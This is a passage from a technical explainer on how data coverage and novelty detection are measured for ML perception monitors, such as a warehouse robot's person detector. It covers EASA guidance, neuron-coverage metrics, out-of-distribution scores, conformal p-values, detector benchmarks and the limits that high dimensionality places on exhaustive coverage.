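Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires test data to cover all the intended operating conditions "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Stefani and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to demonstrate that level. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), they explain that the guidance anticipates pairwise coverage and statistical tests of whether data follow the intended distribution, but sets no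 thresholds for representativeness. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* provides a grid for choosing among methods. EASA proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

Stefani and colleagues suggest thresholds of their own, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each attribute, this compares the intended share P(x) of every value with its share Q(x) in the data:

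D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

They treat a result below 0.05 as strong evidence that the data are representative and a result of 0.5 or more as a threat to that claim. Suppose night frames make up 40% of the frames seen in operation but 5% of the data. The result, D, is then 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.05), or about 0.56, which is above the 0.5 threshold.

The thresholds are much less sensitive to rare conditions. If fog occurs in 0.5% of operation but never in the data, the formula would give infinity, so the method replaces the zero frequency with one in a million. D is then about 0.04, and the data get the best rating even though they contain no foggy frames. The method's second stage checks combinations and would find this gap, but a developer who reported only the divergence would miss it.

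### Looking inside the network

Attribute counts require labels, and people have to decide what to label, so software testers have tried using a network's activations to measure coverage instead. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines the previous layer's outputs into one number, its activation.

The first such measure, neuron coverage, appeared in 2017 in a testing tool called DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. It is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run.

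A refinement called k-multisection neuron coverage also accounts for how strongly each neuron responds. Testers record the range of each neuron's activations on the training data, divide it into k equal sections, and count the sections that the test inputs reach. Suppose a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and k is 5. Test activations of 1, 1.5 and 9 reach only the first and last sections, so the neuron's score is 2/5. With a threshold of zero, ordinary neuron coverage would count the neuron as covered after the first input.

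Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. It has several versions, and one of them uses a ratio of distances:

surprise(x) = ‖a(x) − a(p)‖ / ‖a(p) − a(q)‖

Here a(x) is the list of activations that input x produces in a chosen layer. p is the training input nearest to x in the class that the network assigns to x, and q is the training input nearest to p in any other class. The bars stand for straight-line distance.

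For example, suppose the layer has two neurons and the network classes a new frame as "person". The new frame has activations (4, 6), and the nearest training frame with a person has activations (1, 2), so the distance between them is 5. The clear-path frame nearest to that training frame has activations (11, 2), which is a distance of 10 from it. The surprise is 5/10, or 0.5. If the first distance were 20 and the second were still 10, the surprise would be 2.

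To judge a whole test set, testers divide a range of scores into buckets and report the share of buckets that contain at least one input. If there are ten buckets between 0 and 2 and the test frames fall into six of them, surprise coverage is 60%. For the adequacy of training data, the scores themselves are more useful than the buckets, since many high scores in an operation log would suggest that the training data lack something. (Engineers also use feature distances as run-time alarms.)

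### Do the activation measures find faults?

Neuron coverage can be too easy to achieve. Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments by Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) in which about 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%. In their own tests, two inputs reached 100% on LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because most of its neurons fire for most inputs. They then found many more inputs that the network seemed to get wrong. But coverage doesn't rise this quickly in every network. Ten random inputs reached an average of only 30.5% across three networks in the LeNet family.

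A coverage measure that is harder to satisfy could still be unrelated to how well a network works. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 100 image classifiers and calculated 25 metrics for them, including the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image must change before the network could class it differently. Networks with higher neuron coverage tended to have slightly lower CLEVER scores (correlations between −0.16 and −0.29). When networks were retrained on deliberately altered images, the images that raised coverage more did not improve robustness more.

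That study has limited relevance to the warehouse. It measures robustness to small, targeted changes to an image, whereas a warehouse monitor mostly has to handle ordinary scenes. Its main comparison also used the same test images for every network, so the result doesn't show whether a test set with higher neuron coverage finds more faults.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, addressed that question with natural images. They drew 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and counted how many different faults each set revealed, treating each group of similar misclassified images as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on part of a group. The retrained networks correctly classified about two-thirds of the rest of that group, compared with less than a third of the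 images in other groups.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.22 and was never statistically significant. The k-section measure and surprise coverage did no better there. On other data sets, a few correlations were significant, but they showed no consistent pattern. With 60 test sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so a weak relationship is still possible.

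Geometric diversity, a measure that does not use the tested network, did somewhat better. It uses a separate, pre-trained network to turn each image into a list of features, then calculates the squared volume that these lists span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If the second is (0.8, 0.6), closer to the first, the score drops to 0.36, and two identical images score 0. The correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 on four networks. Even a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation in the number of faults unexplained.

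### A proposed repair and its rejection

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that the older measures fail because they treat neurons as separate units and reduce their activations to a few states. Their alternative, neural coverage or NLC, works on whole layers. For each layer with m neurons, it averages the absolute covariances, which measure how strongly pairs of neurons vary together:

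NLC of a layer = (1/m²) · Σ |covariance of neurons i and j|

The sum covers all pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. The network's NLC is the total over its layers. In the paper's experiments, NLC tracked the diversity of test sets better than earlier measures and helped find more varied errors.

In 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues published *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, which concludes that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage criterion. Their simplest objection is that adding tests can lower the score. If two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding inputs with activations of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original two inputs.

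Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the inputs. In the same example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't tell when they have done enough. It is meant to reflect every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total.

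Kim and Yoo, two of the critics, helped invent a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind the objections. The objections rule out NLC as a measure of how much testing remains, though Kim and colleagues accept that it could help generate tests. They also question the earlier evidence for NLC because it assumed that a test set must have higher coverage if it is more diverse or reveals more faults.

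It is still unclear whether any activation measure can predict real faults. Kim and colleagues note that most studies have used adversarial images as faults, and that the field lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults. Trying to raise the score can also lead testers to generate images that no camera would record. Sahu and Carlan generated images to fill in missing activation patterns for a stop-sign recogniser, which missed 98.33% of the signs in them. Without evidence that such images could occur on a road, we can't use that figure to estimate how often the recogniser would miss signs in operation.

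### Unlisted attributes and unlearned features

Attribute counts can't reveal a gap in an attribute that nobody listed. Sahu and Carlan found 712 of 714 label pairs in a set of railway images, a pairwise coverage of 99.7%, but the images included no fog. They then tested a network that marks out the tracks and other objects. Adding artificial fog to the test images reduced the average overlap between the predicted and true areas from 57.68% to 43.87%. The coverage figure didn't reflect this weakness, though real fog might have a different effect.

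One partial remedy is to check the list and the data against each other. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures for automated driving by de Gelder and colleagues. One is how much of the intended operating domain the recorded drives cover, and the other is how much of the recorded driving fits the listed scenario categories. Driving that fits no category shows that the list is incomplete. But if the categories describe only what the vehicles do, a foggy drive could still fit "car ahead, braking" without revealing that the list omits fog.

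Activations have a similar blind spot. If the warehouse network never learned to distinguish a person lying under a grey blanket from a bare grey floor, frames of the two could produce almost the same activations. The frame with the person would then have a surprise score near zero and add nothing to neuron coverage. Stefani and colleagues warn of the same problem in aviation, where inputs with different meanings may end up close together inside the network.

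Kim and colleagues describe a method by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) that uses neither the hand-made list of attributes nor the tested network's activations. It trains a separate generative model to compress images into a small number of features, then counts combinations of those features. They report a strong correlation with fault detection. But the generative model also learns from a finite set of images, and if it discards the difference between the blanket and the floor, the count can't include that difference.

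## Scoring the novelty of a single input

A coverage figure describes a whole data set, but a running robot has to deal with one frame at a time. Its software can compute a novelty score for each frame and act on the monitor's output only if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise the system abstains, and the robot slows down, relies on another sensor or calls a person.

Engineers set the threshold using familiar data, meaning inputs from the same distribution as the training data. They might score 10,000 ordinary frames that the network didn't see in training and pick a value that 99% of the scores fall below. The system then rejects about 1% of familiar frames, or 360 an hour at ten frames a second. Engineers can do this without any examples of new inputs, but then they don't know how many new inputs will score below the threshold.

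### Four scores that can disagree

Most novelty scores use the last two layers of a classifier. The second-to-last layer turns an image into a list of features, a. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit and written z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Here are four common scores, written so that a higher value always means a more novel input:

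| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − max p_k | no class clearly wins |
| Energy | −ln Σ e^(z_k) | all the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | smallest value over classes c of (a − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ_c) | the features are far from every class centre |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖a − a₍k₎‖ | few training inputs have similar features |

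In the third row, μ_c is the average feature list of class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features usually vary around those averages. Dividing by S gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data barely vary. In the fourth row, a₍k₎ is the k-th nearest training input. Reward models have no classes, so MSP and energy don't carry over directly, but the two distances can still measure how far a new answer's features are from those of the answers in the training comparisons.

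A small invented example shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose the warehouse network has only two features and its last layer passes them on unchanged, so the first feature is the logit for "person" and the second is the logit for "clear". It learned from eight frames:

- person: (4, 1), (4, −1), (10, 1), (10, −1)
- clear: (3, 8), (3, 6), (−3, 8), (−3, 6)

The class centres are (7, 0) and (0, 7). Around them, the first feature has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore the squared difference in the first feature divided by 9, plus the squared difference in the second. With so little data, let each threshold be the highest score among the eight training frames, using the distance to the nearest other frame for the last score. Four new frames then arrive:

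| New frame | 1 − max p | Energy | Mahalanobis² | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.047 | −4.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (4, 6.6) | **0.069** | −6.67 | 1.94 | 1.17 |
| (3.5, 0) | 0.029 | **−3.53** | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| (11, 2) | 0.0001 | −11.00 | **5.78** | 1.41 |
| (7, 0) | 0.0009 | −7.00 | 0.00 | **3.16** |

Each frame exceeds exactly one threshold. The first has a fairly high "person" logit but a higher "clear" logit, so the network's confidence is lower than usual. The second has two weak logits. The third is close to a training frame, but differs from it mostly in a direction in which the features hardly vary. The fourth is at the centre of the "person" class, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, yet no training frame is near it. This is because the "person" frames form two separate groups, perhaps people far away and people close up, which the Mahalanobis distance treats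 as one.

Nothing in the table shows which of the four frames are really new, or on which of them the monitor would be wrong.

### Conformal p-values fix the false-alarm rate

Conformal p-values turn any novelty score into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from a calibration set of n familiar inputs that played no part in training the score. For a new frame, the p-value is:

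p = (1 + number of calibration frames that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration frames score at least as high as the new frame, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. If the rule is to raise an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less, the new frame triggers an alarm.

This works because, if the new frame comes from the same distribution as the calibration frames and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This holds for any score and any distribution, but the frames must be independent, so engineers can't use 999 consecutive frames from a video.

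The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, and the true rate for any one set can be higher. With 999 frames, it exceeds 1.6% for about one set in 20. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that hold for a given calibration set with a chosen probability. For a single threshold, an easier method is to raise an alarm only when a new frame scores above the fifth-highest calibration score instead of the tenth-highest. This keeps the true rate below 1% for more than 95% of calibration sets, but it also produces fewer alarms on novel inputs.

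Even an exact 1% can be a lot. If one frame in 10,000 is new and the detector catches every one of them, about 99% of its alarms are still false. (Pooling scores over time to detect a change in the whole stream is a separate test.)

The guarantee does not limit the miss rate on new inputs. A novelty score that is just a random number unrelated to the image still gives valid conformal p-values. On average, it flags 1% of familiar frames as new, but it also catches only 1% of the new ones. The calibration set contains only familiar frames, so it can't be used to tell this useless score from a good one.

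Calibration sets can also contain unnoticed outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that these usually make the p-values too large, so the detector misses more real outliers. It also notes that the false-alarm guarantee can fail if the outliers score lower than familiar data. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration frames came through a fogged lens and have the 20 highest scores. The threshold then falls in the middle of the fogged frames' scores, and the detector will miss about half of all later fogged frames.

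Developers can instead tune the threshold on examples of expected trouble. However, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't make it easy to find. They first chose thresholds that maximised the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are justified. In 116 of 864 experiments, the detector then rejected every test image. Developers who already have examples of a threat would also normally add them to the training data.

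### Unsure, unusual or from another distribution

MSP and energy depend on how sure the network is about which known label to assign, and feature distances depend on whether the input produces unusual features. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution, and that choosing among these scores or adjusting them will not fix the problem.

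Networks often have low confidence on familiar images and high confidence on new ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects from several classes, so even a good network should have low confidence in any one class. When Li and colleagues tested how well the confidence-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The scores did no better than chance on close-ups of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, because the networks were as confident about them as about familiar images.

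Across 14 networks and three sets of new images, MSP accepted 66.5% of the new images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The other confidence-based scores accepted more than 60%. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a different source, image captions. This high rate is less of a concern because the caption pairs call for the same kinds of judgement as the training pairs, so the model may have been right about many of them.

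Feature distances also fail when a network hasn't learned the features that distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. The network in the earlier example, which knew only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, scored an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs even though it classified 95% of images of its own three classes correctly. Training rewards features that separate those classes, and whatever distinguishes a dog from a cat doesn't help with that, so the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

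Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the scores. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and new images, information no real detector has. On the harder sets of new images, the oracle still couldn't clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. Still, a real detector is unlikely to do much better than the oracle.

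Much of the rest of the error came from irrelevant features. A rough calculation shows why these matter. Suppose a familiar image has independent, normally distributed features, and a new image differs from it by five standard deviations in one feature only:

| | 2 features | 800 features |
|---|---|---|
| Typical squared Mahalanobis distance, familiar image | 2 ± 2 | 800 ± 40 |
| Typical value for the new image | 26 | 824 |

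With two features, the new image stands out at once. With 800, the ordinary variation in the other 799 features hides it.

Li and colleagues tested this by choosing the feature directions with hindsight. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on familiar and new images together, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers (a newer type of image network).

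However, directions chosen to detect one kind of novel input didn't always work for others. For one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions that were best for detecting new object classes made the same score much worse at detecting textures and a set of nature photographs. An engineer who expected fogged lenses could pick the directions that best detect fog, but this might make the detector worse at noticing a child.

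### The proposed repairs

Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis distance might catch novel inputs that one score alone would miss. It helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. If a network gives dogs and cats the same features, it also gives them the same logits, so combining the scores adds nothing.

A more ambitious fix is outlier exposure, in which developers also train the network on unrelated images, for which it should give all classes equal probability. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, used photographs of food as examples of unfamiliar inputs to train a separate detector on a network's output probabilities. They reported that such training generalises well to other unknown inputs. Li and colleagues also found better detection for most new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look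 very different from the photographs used as outliers.

But the network became more than 10 points less accurate on familiar classes shown in a changed style or quality. This could be a bad trade-off for a warehouse, where a monitor that still recognises people through a slightly dirty lens is more useful than one that only detects the dirt.

Developers can also add an explicit class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Ensembles and similar methods estimate uncertainty about a model's parameters, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not new kinds of input exist. Density models estimate how probable an image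 is under the training distribution, not how likely it is to have come from a different one.

Scale helps. MSP accepted 77% of images from new classes similar to those in ImageNet when it used the mid-sized network ResNet-50, and 56% when it used the largest version of DINOv2, which was pre-trained on a very large set of internet images. Even with the larger network, the oracle's error was more than 5%. Some of the improvement in other large networks may not reflect better detection of unknown inputs, because their pre-training data included the supposedly new classes.

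Li and colleagues make a good case that none of these scores comes with a general guarantee, but their experiments don't show that the scores are useless for every kind of change. Most of the image tests used new classes, for which a classifier has no correct label. These tests are weaker evidence about changes in appearance, where the classifier's answer may still be right.

### Judging a detector by the errors it catches

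Guérin and colleagues had already proposed in 2022 that researchers stop asking whether an input is novel and ask only whether the network gets it wrong. They call inputs the network gets wrong "out of model scope", and they judge a detector by how many of these it rejects and how many correct answers it rejects.

To see how much this can change the ranking, suppose 100 of 1,000 warehouse frames are new. The monitor is wrong on 30 of the new frames and 9 of the 900 familiar ones.

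| | Perfect novelty detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| New frames rejected | 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Familiar frames rejected | 0 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Errors caught | 30 of 39 (77%) | 36 of 39 (92%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 70 | 14 |

The second detector looks poor as a novelty detector. It catches more errors, though, and stops the robot needlessly only a fifth as often.

Guérin and colleagues found differences of this kind when they compared six detectors on 27 sets of changed or new images, using two networks. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of activations for each class and rejects anything outside it, caught the largest share of errors, but a comparison based on novelty did not show this. Fitting the detector only on training images that the network had classified correctly takes almost no extra work. It raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%,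 while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

Error-based evaluation is the better choice for a safety monitor because a missed person matters whether or not the frame was unusual. It still requires choosing test inputs, because the 77% in the first column would be different with another mix of new frames.

### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three detectors on 79 data sets covering new classes, noise, faulty images, changed conditions and adversarial attacks. One detector reconstructed each input image, Outside-the-Box examined the classifier's activations, and ODIN used adjusted output confidence. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a detector that is always right, 0 for guessing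 and −1 for one that is always wrong. They concluded that, overall, the three were no more accurate than a random detector.

The best result on new classes was 0.23. The classifier alone scored 0.96 on familiar traffic signs, but adding a detector reduced this to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the detectors rejected many correct answers. Some individual results were much better. The detector that reconstructed images scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow, where it caught 71% of the altered images without a false alarm, but it scored −0.28 in heavy fog.

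This benchmark is old and used a small network with about 100,000 parameters. Its scores also depend on the chosen thresholds. ODIN rejected nearly every familiar traffic sign in some tests, and a different threshold might have evaluated it more fairly. The benchmark therefore leaves open whether larger models still have the problem.

Novelty scores can miss most novel images even when they use a large network. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". The paper tested combinations of eight ImageNet classifiers and 21 novelty scores. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best combination, which used the 6.7-billion-parameter network DINOv3, still accepted 64.4% of the novel ones. ResNet-50,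 with 26 million parameters, accepted 80.2%.

These images are unusually hard, since they had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. The same paper shows that the result depends heavily on which images are used. With another large network, EVA-02, the share of new images accepted ranged from 1.2% for a set of plant photographs to 65.0% for the new benchmark, even though the researchers used the best of the 21 scores for each set. A developer could therefore claim to have solved the problem by reporting only the result for the plant photographs.

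Vision-language models offer a different way to detect new objects. They place images and text in a common space, so a detector can compare an image with the names of the known classes and also with a list of names for other things. The score is the share of the image's total similarity that falls on the known names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several such lists with a model called SigLIP 2:

| Names available to the detector | New images accepted |
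|---|---|
| Known classes only | 71.8% |
| Known classes and a general dictionary | 68.9% |
| Known classes and about 19,600 similar things, listed by a language model | 51.3% |
| Known classes and the correct names of the new objects | 6.0% |

The last row isn't a usable detector, because it requires knowing in advance what new things will turn up. It does show that the model's features contain enough information to separate most of the new images. The missing piece is that advance knowledge, which agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment, where they chose feature directions with hindsight.

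*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared large pre-trained vision models without further tuning. DINOv2 beat the others by a large margin, but the paper shows examples where DINOv2's features separate familiar and new images poorly.

### Broken cameras and cigarette butts

Engineers have a reasonable reply to all this. A score that can't tell a dog from a cat may still notice that the camera has failed, and that is worth something. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested this idea with images from an industrial machine that sorts food. They trained small networks to recognise particular foods, then presented other foods, foreign objects such as glass and stones, and 25 kinds of artificial image, including simulated camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors. The table gives the share of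 new images that five of their 22 scores accepted at a threshold that accepts 99% of familiar food:

| Score | Faults and other artificial images | Foreign objects | Other foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 2.4% | 36.9% | 54.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 32.5% | 58.3% | 68.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.1% | 57.9% | 65.5% |
| Energy | 68.9% | 69.8% | 78.7% |
| MSP | 79.7% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in several layers with those seen in training, stopped almost all of the artificial images. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the most familiar score, let through four out of five. The engineers' reply that novelty scores catch gross changes is therefore true of some scores but not of MSP. Larger networks, including a vision-language model, had no clear advantage.

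Even GRAM made mistakes that no person would make. With a network for sorting almonds and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar items, it accepted 57.6% of cigarette butts and 90.6% of wood pellets. Such weaknesses may not show up in AUROC. OpenMax, another score in the comparison, had an AUROC of 0.90 for foreign objects but accepted 80% of them at a threshold that accepted 99% of familiar items.

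A fair way to judge a novelty score is by what it adds to the rest of the system, since nobody has to rely on it alone. Suppose the warehouse monitor misses 100 hazards in a year, 50 because of a fogged or failing camera and 50 because the network mistakes a person for part of the shelving. A score that catches 98% of the first group and 10% of the second would catch 54 of the 100. That is a large improvement for an inexpensive addition, but the system would still miss 46 hazards. The engineers should also count the needless stops the score causes, and check whether a plain test for dark, frozen or blurred images would have caught most of the same 54.

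A detector's speed also matters. In the 2021 benchmark, the detectors took about 96% of the total processing time. The slowest needed 0.22 seconds per image, which is too long for a robot that receives ten frames a second.

A layer also adds less when it fails on the same frames as the other layers. A novelty score computed from the monitor's own features will probably miss a person under a grey blanket whenever the monitor does, because both lack the feature that would reveal the person. Ferreira and colleagues describe safety rules that use separate distance sensors to check whether a vehicle can stop before it reaches an obstacle. Such a rule could stop the robot without recognising that there is a person under the blanket.

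## Why high-dimensional perception data cannot be covered exhaustively

Attribute lists and network features both omit some of the information in an image. Engineers could avoid this by covering the raw images themselves, but there are far too many possible images.

### Counting cells

Suppose engineers divide every axis of a space into ten ranges and want one example in each resulting cell. They need 10 examples for one axis, 100 for two and 10^d for d axes. At ten frames a second, the warehouse camera takes about 315 million frames a year, which could fill the cells for eight axes if the frames were varied enough. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has three numbers per pixel and therefore 150,528 axes. Text has the same problem. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word answers.

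Most of these pixel arrays look like television static, and no warehouse camera will ever record them. A fairer count would include only the ways real images vary. Researchers call this number the intrinsic or effective dimension.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between images. In d dimensions, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by 2^d, so the larger sphere should contain about 2^d times as many neighbours. When d is large, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore all at nearly the same distance. If T₁, T₂ and so on up to T_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate for that image is:

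d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(T_k / T_j) for j = 1 to k − 1)

Distances of 5, 8 and 10 give an estimate of about 2, while distances of 9.5, 9.8 and 10 give about 28.

Combining the estimates from many images, Pope and colleagues got an intrinsic dimension of 7 to 13 for handwritten digits and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on k. As a check, they generated artificial dog pictures from ten freely varying numbers, and the estimates were near 10. The true value for real photographs is unknown, and other methods give different values. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), four variants of one estimator gave values from 22 to 59 for ImageNet's butterfly pictures.

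The differences matter a great deal. Here is how long the warehouse camera would take to record one frame per cell, if every frame fell into a new cell:

| Effective dimension | Two ranges per axis | Ten ranges per axis |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78 days | 3 × 10¹⁷ years |
| 43 | 28,000 years | 3 × 10³⁴ years |
| 59 | 1.8 billion years | 3 × 10⁵⁰ years |

The 78-day estimate uses only two ranges per axis, which is so coarse that a person touching the robot and a person several metres away could share a cell. It also gives the number of axes without identifying them, so engineers couldn't check which cells were full.

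Networks learn from far less data than exhaustive coverage would require. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two dog breeds in generated images. The classifiers needed more images when the effective dimension was higher, but image size made little difference. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, compared 109 public data sets with 2 to 3,758 features and found only weak links between dimension and how well models generalised.

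A network can be right about inputs from a grid cell with no training examples because it has learned a rule that also holds there. It can therefore have good average accuracy without examples in every cell, but that average doesn't show where the rule stops holding.

### Outside the convex hull

A more modest aim is for every new image to lie between training images. This usually means lying inside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The convex hull of three points is a triangle. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call it interpolation when a new point lies inside the hull and extrapolation when it lies outside. They argue that interpolation almost never happens above roughly 100 dimensions.

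Suppose an image consists of 100 independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of those numbers add up to about 100, so a new image lies about 10 units from the origin. How far each training image extends in the direction of the new one is also normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the furthest of 10,000 training images usually extends just under 4 units. A weighted average of training images can't extend further than the furthest of them, so the new image is far outside their convex hull. Developers would need roughly 10²³ training images before one was likely to extend 10 units in that direction.

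The number of samples needed depends on the distribution. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that puts the threshold near 2^(d/2)/d samples when d is large. A new point almost certainly falls outside the samples' convex hull if there are far fewer samples than this, and inside it if there are far more. The formula gives about 670,000 samples for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

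Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, picked some of its 512 features at random, and checked how many of 100,000 test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. The share also fell to almost zero when they used raw pixels, long before they had included the whole image.

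If there are more dimensions than samples, the convex hull of the samples has no volume. For example, three points in a room form a flat triangle, and a fourth point placed at random will almost never land exactly on it. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the same holds for any data set with more features than examples, such as 10,000 frames of 150,528 numbers each.

Nearly all test images fall outside the convex hull of the training data, and the network still classifies most of them correctly, so hull membership can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A robot that stopped for every frame outside the hull would stop at almost every frame. The hull can still be informative for data with a handful of features, and Barbiero and colleagues expect predictions outside it to be harder in most practical cases. For camera images, a test of trust needs a different definition of "inside the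 data".

### Does a better set of coordinates help?

Whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates we use. Suppose a camera has photographed an object from every tenth degree around a circle. A new view from 45 degrees is inside the hull if we describe each view by its angle, since 45 lies between 40 and 50. But the same view is outside the hull if we use the camera's position on a flat map, because the circle curves outside the straight line between the two neighbouring positions.

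In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) used this idea to answer Balestriero and colleagues. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then compressed the activations of a 128-neuron layer with an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The classifier worked about as well on activations reconstructed from eight numbers, and sometimes only four, as on the originals. In these compressed coordinates, most test images lay inside the hull.

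When each image was described by 16 numbers, only about half the images fell outside the convex hull of the training examples, so those inside and outside could be compared. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than hull membership did. Images close to a training example were likely to get the right label even if they were just outside the hull, and errors were more likely for images far from any example, even inside it.

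Balestriero and colleagues had already objected to arguments of this kind. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and compressed them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the resulting pictures, many corners wrongly appeared to lie between others. An image might likewise fall inside the hull only because the compression removed what made it different.

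Bonnasse-Gahot has a partial defence because the classifier remained accurate after the compression. This suggests that the discarded information wasn't needed to classify test images from the same source as the training images. He didn't test new kinds of object, so the information may still be needed for those.

His results undermine the idea that networks must be guessing on almost every image because it lies outside the hull. In suitable coordinates, closeness to the training data still helps predict accuracy. But the results give no upper limit on the error rate at a given distance. Low effective dimension also describes only the images already collected.

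### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

Developers could instead train a generative model to estimate a probability density over images, and reject any image whose density is too low. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994.

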